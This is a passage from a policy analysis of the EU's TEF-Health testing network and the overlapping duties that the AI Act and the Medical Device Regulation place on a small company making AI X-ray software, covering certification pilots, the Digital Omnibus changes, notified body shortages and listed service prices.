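The other work package, which includes the "agile certification" process in which sandboxes were to play a part, has less public output. MEDICA, a medical trade fair, reported that the partners were also developing standardised test protocols. But neither its report nor the legal analysis by Gobert and colleagues explains the steps of the process, and no published deliverable on it seems to exist. The name "agile" presumably comes from software development, in which a team builds and tests a product in short rounds. For the X-ray company, agile certification might mean testing each version of the software with an agreed protocol and building up the evidence for the notified body along the way, rather than compiling it all at the end. The company would then find problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix.

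The company would still need its MDR certificate, so it could save time only by preparing better or by working with a notified body that already knows and trusts the test protocols. The second route would help far more companies, but notified bodies would have to agree to the protocols in advance.

Individual partners also sell help with regulation. TEF-Health's *Belgian Node Brochure* (2026) lists guidance from the research centre Multitel on how to bring AI medical software into conformity. VITO, another Belgian research organisation, offers checks for fairness and bias, and training in regulatory science.

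According to TEF-Health's page of success stories (2026), its first service to a small company was an assessment by LNE, the French metrology institute, of how the company developed and evaluated its AI. In another pilot, the makers of CardioAI, software that helps doctors interpret ECGs, sought help with the regulatory barrier that kept it off the market. These services may be valuable to the companies, but they are not yet a certification process that others could follow.

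### Progress against the roadmap

TEF-Health's own roadmap gives dates for most of this work:

| Period | Planned | Public results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2026 | Quality criteria and reference metrics for data and algorithms | Metric Hub, for data, without thresholds |
| 2026 to 2027 | A model process for agile certification in line with the MDR, links with notified bodies, and demonstrations with small companies | Individual pilots with companies, but apparently no published process |
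| From 2028 | Published standards for AI in medical devices | Not yet due |

The project's work on data is roughly on schedule, although it has produced a set of measurements without pass marks, which is less than the term "quality criteria" suggests. The certification pilots have another year to run, so it would be unfair to call them late. It is more surprising that links with notified bodies come so near the end of the project, since TÜV has been a partner from the start and the project's approach depends on these bodies accepting the results.

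The 2028 goal looks the hardest to reach. It falls after the first funding term, and TEF-Health cannot issue European standards itself. If the standards are to be harmonised under the AI Act, the Commission would also have to drop its objection to separate standards for each sector. TEF-Health could publish technical guidance without approval, but that would carry no presumption of conformity. It would probably do better to get methods such as Metric Hub into the general standards while JTC 21 is still writing them, and the committee is unlikely to wait until 2028.

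## Whether TEF-Health can ease the double burden of the AI Act and the MDR (2025 to 2026)

From 2 August 2028, the X-ray company will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the MDR's. How much extra work this means depends on how much the two laws' requirements overlap. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) compares them in detail in its official *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), also known as MDCG 2025-6. The MDCG and its AI counterpart, the AI Board, endorsed the FAQ in June 2025. It is not legally binding, and it still gives the dates from before the Digital Omnibus.

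### Where the two laws overlap

| Subject | What the MDR already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | A system for the whole life of the device | Procedures specific to AI, for example on data governance |
| Risk management | Continuous work on risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights, including those from biased data |
| Data | Robust and representative clinical data for evaluating the device | Quality requirements for the data that trains, validates and tests the model |
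| Traceability | Tracking of the device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of how the software operates |
| Human oversight | A design that reduces errors by users | A design that lets a person supervise the system and intervene |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data |
| Testing | A clinical evaluation | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
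| Monitoring after sale | Surveillance of safety and performance | Where relevant, a check on how the system interacts with other AI systems |

The company can keep a single set of technical documentation for both laws and add the AI procedures to its existing quality management system, which MDCG strongly encourages. For quality management and monitoring after sale, the AI Act mostly adds chapters to documents the company already keeps.

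Training data and logging require more new work. Under the MDR, the company has to show that its software works on the kind of patients it is meant for. Under the AI Act, it also has to document where the software's training images came from and examine them for bias. If it never recorded where the images came from, it cannot make up for that by adding a chapter to the file.

The two laws also have separate rules for later changes to the software. The AI Act has its own concept of "substantial modification", so a change might require a new assessment under one law but not the other. If the software keeps learning after sale, the company can describe the planned changes in advance and have the notified body check them during the first assessment. Those changes then need no new assessment under the AI Act and, according to MDCG, should not count as changes to the certified device under the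 MDR either. This could spare a company that retrains its model every few months many repeated assessments.

### One assessment, but perhaps too few assessors

The single assessment for both laws follows the MDR's procedure, including its rules on sampling. For class IIa, the notified body reviews the documentation of at least one representative device in each category before it issues a certificate. This helps a manufacturer with a dozen similar products, but not the X-ray company, which has only one.

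The company's notified body will eventually need a designation under the AI Act too. Taylor (2025), in *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation*, reports that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned the Commission in October 2025 about a shortage of assessors. On a panel covered by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, a Philips manager cited Team-NB's finding that only 20 of its 44 members were interested in the designation.

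Team-NB and Philips both have an interest in the matter, since Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier designation process and Philips makes medical devices. Still, the figure is worrying, because notified bodies earn fees from assessments and more than half did not seem to want this work. If the X-ray company's notified body is one of them, the company will have to find another, which won't know its product.

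The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, temporarily lets notified bodies under the MDR assess the AI requirements before they have the new designation, provided that the authorities have already checked certain conditions on their independence and competence. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end six months before the high-risk duties begin. The article sets only the deadline for applying, so it is unclear what a notified body may do if it has applied by then but is still waiting for a decision.

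### The dispute over double regulation

Device industry groups, including MedTech Europe and the German association BVMed, argued for a single route to compliance through the MDR and IVDR alone, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament proposed moving both laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws. For products covered by Section B laws, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU instead writes corresponding requirements into the product laws.

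Talks failed on 28 April 2026, but a deal on 7 May moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A. The Commission must now add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, so machinery makers will still have to meet them, but under one law instead of two.

The industry has a reasonable case. The X-ray company already has a quality management system, a clinical evaluation and a notified body. The AI Act has its own concepts of risk, quality and change, so the company has to explain some of the same work twice.

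The main argument for keeping both laws is that the MDR does not explicitly address AI-specific risks. Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus lists these risks as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency. It also says that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. Yet recital 5 of the same regulation justifies a new Commission power partly by the need to minimise duplication.

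The industry seems right about quality management and monitoring after sale, where the duties overlap heavily. Its case is much weaker on training data, because a clinical evaluation can show that the X-ray software worked on the patients in the study, but not which patients were missing from the training images. Moving the MDR to Section B could have preserved the duties on training data, but only if the EU had written them into device law in time.

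The dispute continues in a separate reform of the MDR and IVDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The reform would make the device laws the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. It was still a proposal in May 2026, when Taylor Wessing expected it to become the main forum for the question. If Parliament and the Council adopt it as proposed, the industry will get much of what it failed to get in the Omnibus.

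### What the Omnibus changed for the X-ray company

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI medical devices by one year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had wanted a conditional start date, but the negotiators chose fixed dates.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit duplicated duties through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that supplement a law. The Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where the MDR gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more, so the company might not know its final list of duties until February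 2028.

Judging by the overlaps above, parts of the rules on quality management and risk management are good candidates for such limits, but the rules on training data and logging are poor ones because the MDR has no close equivalent. Until the Commission acts, the company has to prepare for all of these rules.

The Commission must also create a simplified technical documentation form for small companies, and notified bodies must accept it. Small companies without partner or linked enterprises may simplify parts of their quality management system. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on fitting the AI requirements into existing procedures. These measures could save the X-ray company more work than any adviser could, because they reduce what it has to produce.

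The transition rule may matter even more. If the company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. MDCG had interpreted the earlier text more strictly, applying the deadline to each individual product rather than to the type. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but it is not obvious whether this includes software for public hospitals.

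This gives the company a strong incentive to reach the market before August 2028. It also discourages the company from changing its software afterwards, which is a drawback for a technology that usually improves with new data.

### What TEF-Health can offer, and at what price

To get a discount from TEF-Health, the X-ray company must be a small or medium-sized enterprise in the EU or the European Economic Area. According to TEF-Health's conditions from June 2026, the company may not have shareholders outside that area. A start-up with an American investor would therefore pay the full price. The discount counts as state aid, with a limit of 300,000 euros per company over three years.

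The application takes about 45 working days to evaluate. There is no minimum score, but the service providers choose whom to take on, and their capacity is limited. In its original FAQ, reproduced in TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, the Commission promised small companies access "without paying". In practice they may have to pay something, although many price ranges start at zero.

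These are some of the services the company might use:

| Burden | Service and provider | Listed price in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Regulatory strategy, Charité Healthcare Services | 1,170 to 54,000 |
| Legal advice | Regulatory roadmap and check for gaps in the documentation, Instituto Pedro Nunes (Portugal) | 0 to 120 |
| Test data | Annotated clinical datasets, HUmani (Belgium) | 48 to 202 |
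| Test data | Assessment of dataset quality, LNE | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Testing | Performance on test datasets, LNE | 6,000 to 12,000 |
| Clinical evidence | Support with the clinical evaluation, Charité Healthcare Services | 1,170 to 54,000 |
| Clinical evidence | Collection of clinical data, described as "Clinical Data Support", Charité Healthcare Services | 4,500 to 900,000 |
| Documentation | Help with the quality management system, Instituto Pedro Nunes | 0 to 120 |

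The prices are hard to compare because most have no unit. The smallest are presumably per hour, while some of the larger ones look like prices for a whole project.

A legal adviser can explain which duties apply and where the company's file has gaps, which is useful to a small team that has never dealt with a notified body. But no adviser can know yet which duties the Commission will limit, so advice from early 2027 may need an update by the end of the year. TEF-Health's interpretation of the law also does not bind the notified body or the authorities.

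TEF-Health can probably help most with test data, because a small company has trouble getting hospital data on its own. TEF-Health's Belgian brochure describes HUmani as a network of five hospitals with a structured patient database. The University Hospital in Martin, Slovakia, offers to evaluate AI in radiology. Tests at several hospitals could show that a company's X-ray software fails on images from a type of machine missing from its training data. The company would then have to find more images and retrain the software, and a good test result would not make up for poor training data.

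Checking for ethnic bias could be harder. The AI Act lets the company process sensitive personal data for this purpose when other data is not enough, but only if no other party can access it. The company therefore probably could not use this exception to send the data to a TEF-Health partner. It would need another legal basis, or a hospital that could lawfully run the check on data the hospital already holds.

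TEF-Health's hospitals can help design and run clinical studies, and HUmani offers services like those of a contract research organisation, a firm that manages clinical trials for manufacturers. This help mostly eases the burden of the MDR, which is the law that requires clinical evidence. A well-planned study could serve both laws if it also measured accuracy in different patient groups. Cost may be an obstacle, since the upper end of Charité's range for clinical data is three times the most state aid a company can receive.

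**Documentation.** LNE helps small companies prepare for the AI Act and CE marking. According to EBRAINS's *Service Provider’s Pitches #1*, it also draws on insights from notified bodies, and its customers include Median Technologies, a French company developing an AI-based medical device. This help could spare the X-ray company several rounds of questions, though it may be somewhat less useful once the Commission's simplified form is available. The company remains responsible for what it submits.

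TEF-Health cannot shorten the queue for a notified body. In its FAQ, the Commission expects it to have contacts with the bodies involved in certification "without replacing them". However, a well-prepared company may get through the assessment faster once the assessment starts.

BSI's *Conformity Assessment Fees* (2025) lists a standard rate of 4,356 euros a day for assessing AI documentation, datasets and models, or about 3,700 euros with the 15 percent discount for small companies. LNE's checks of data quality, performance, robustness and cybersecurity would together cost 18,000 to 36,000 euros if its prices are per service. To recover that through lower fees alone, a small company would need the checks to save it roughly five to ten days of assessment. The checks could also justify their price by revealing a serious flaw before the notified body finds it.

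Where standards are missing, TEF-Health can offer measurement methods such as Metric Hub, but these give no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus may eventually help more. It requires the Commission to request standards or similar documents that make it easier to comply with the AI Act and product laws together, which could give medical companies some of the guidance they lack. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but there is no deadline for finishing the documents.

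### How many companies have used it

TEF-Health's *Impact* page gave these figures in August 2026:

- 346 services in the public catalogue, from 35 institutions
- 158 contracts for services
- 100 organisations served, 95 percent of them small or medium-sized among the 98 whose size is known
- 23 services provided across a national border
- an average gain of 0.9 technology readiness levels per service

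A hundred customers is respectable for a network that offered almost no services in 2023. But if each contract covers one service, more than half of the catalogue has never had a customer. Only about 15 percent of the contracts were cross-border, which is low for a European network. National funding may partly explain this. TEF-Health's Portuguese call, for example, offered only the services of Portuguese partners.

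These figures come from the project itself and are weak evidence about the double burden. Companies declare their own starting readiness level, and a product can move up a level without coming any closer to compliance. It would be more useful to know how many customers later obtained an MDR certificate, how long it took them, and how they compared with similar companies that had no help, but the page doesn't include this information.

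Individual cases have similar limits. CoordinaTEF's *Faster Detection of Urinary Tract Infections with AI* describes how engineers from the Belgian research centre CETIC reviewed a hospital's prediction tool, from data preparation to deployment. The review gave the hospital a valuable outside opinion on whether the tool was ready for clinical use. But if the hospital uses the tool only in-house, it probably does not face the double burden.

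### Seven months without funding

TEF-Health's discounts end by 31 December 2027, seven months before the high-risk duties begin. Companies have to prepare before then, so the discounts can still be useful. TEF-Health could even help the X-ray company avoid the double burden for a while. If the company tests its software in early 2027 and gets its MDR certificate in time to sell the first copy before August 2028, it will benefit from the transition rule.

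A company that starts later will have more difficulty. The delegated acts may not enter into force until early 2028, so the subsidised advice may end before advisers can say with some confidence what the two laws require together.

TEF-Health's partners expect the network to continue, and the University of Žilina bases this expectation on the role of testing facilities in the AI Act. The network might also continue for practical reasons. The Commission required applicants to present a business plan for the time after EU funding, and hospitals and institutes such as LNE will still exist in 2028 and can keep selling their services.

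It is less certain that small companies can afford them. According to TEF-Health's *TEF Health Call 2026* (2026), six of the nine participating countries add national funding to the EU's contribution. Unless these countries or the EU fund a second term, the X-ray company may have to pay full price for its tests just as it starts to need them for both laws.
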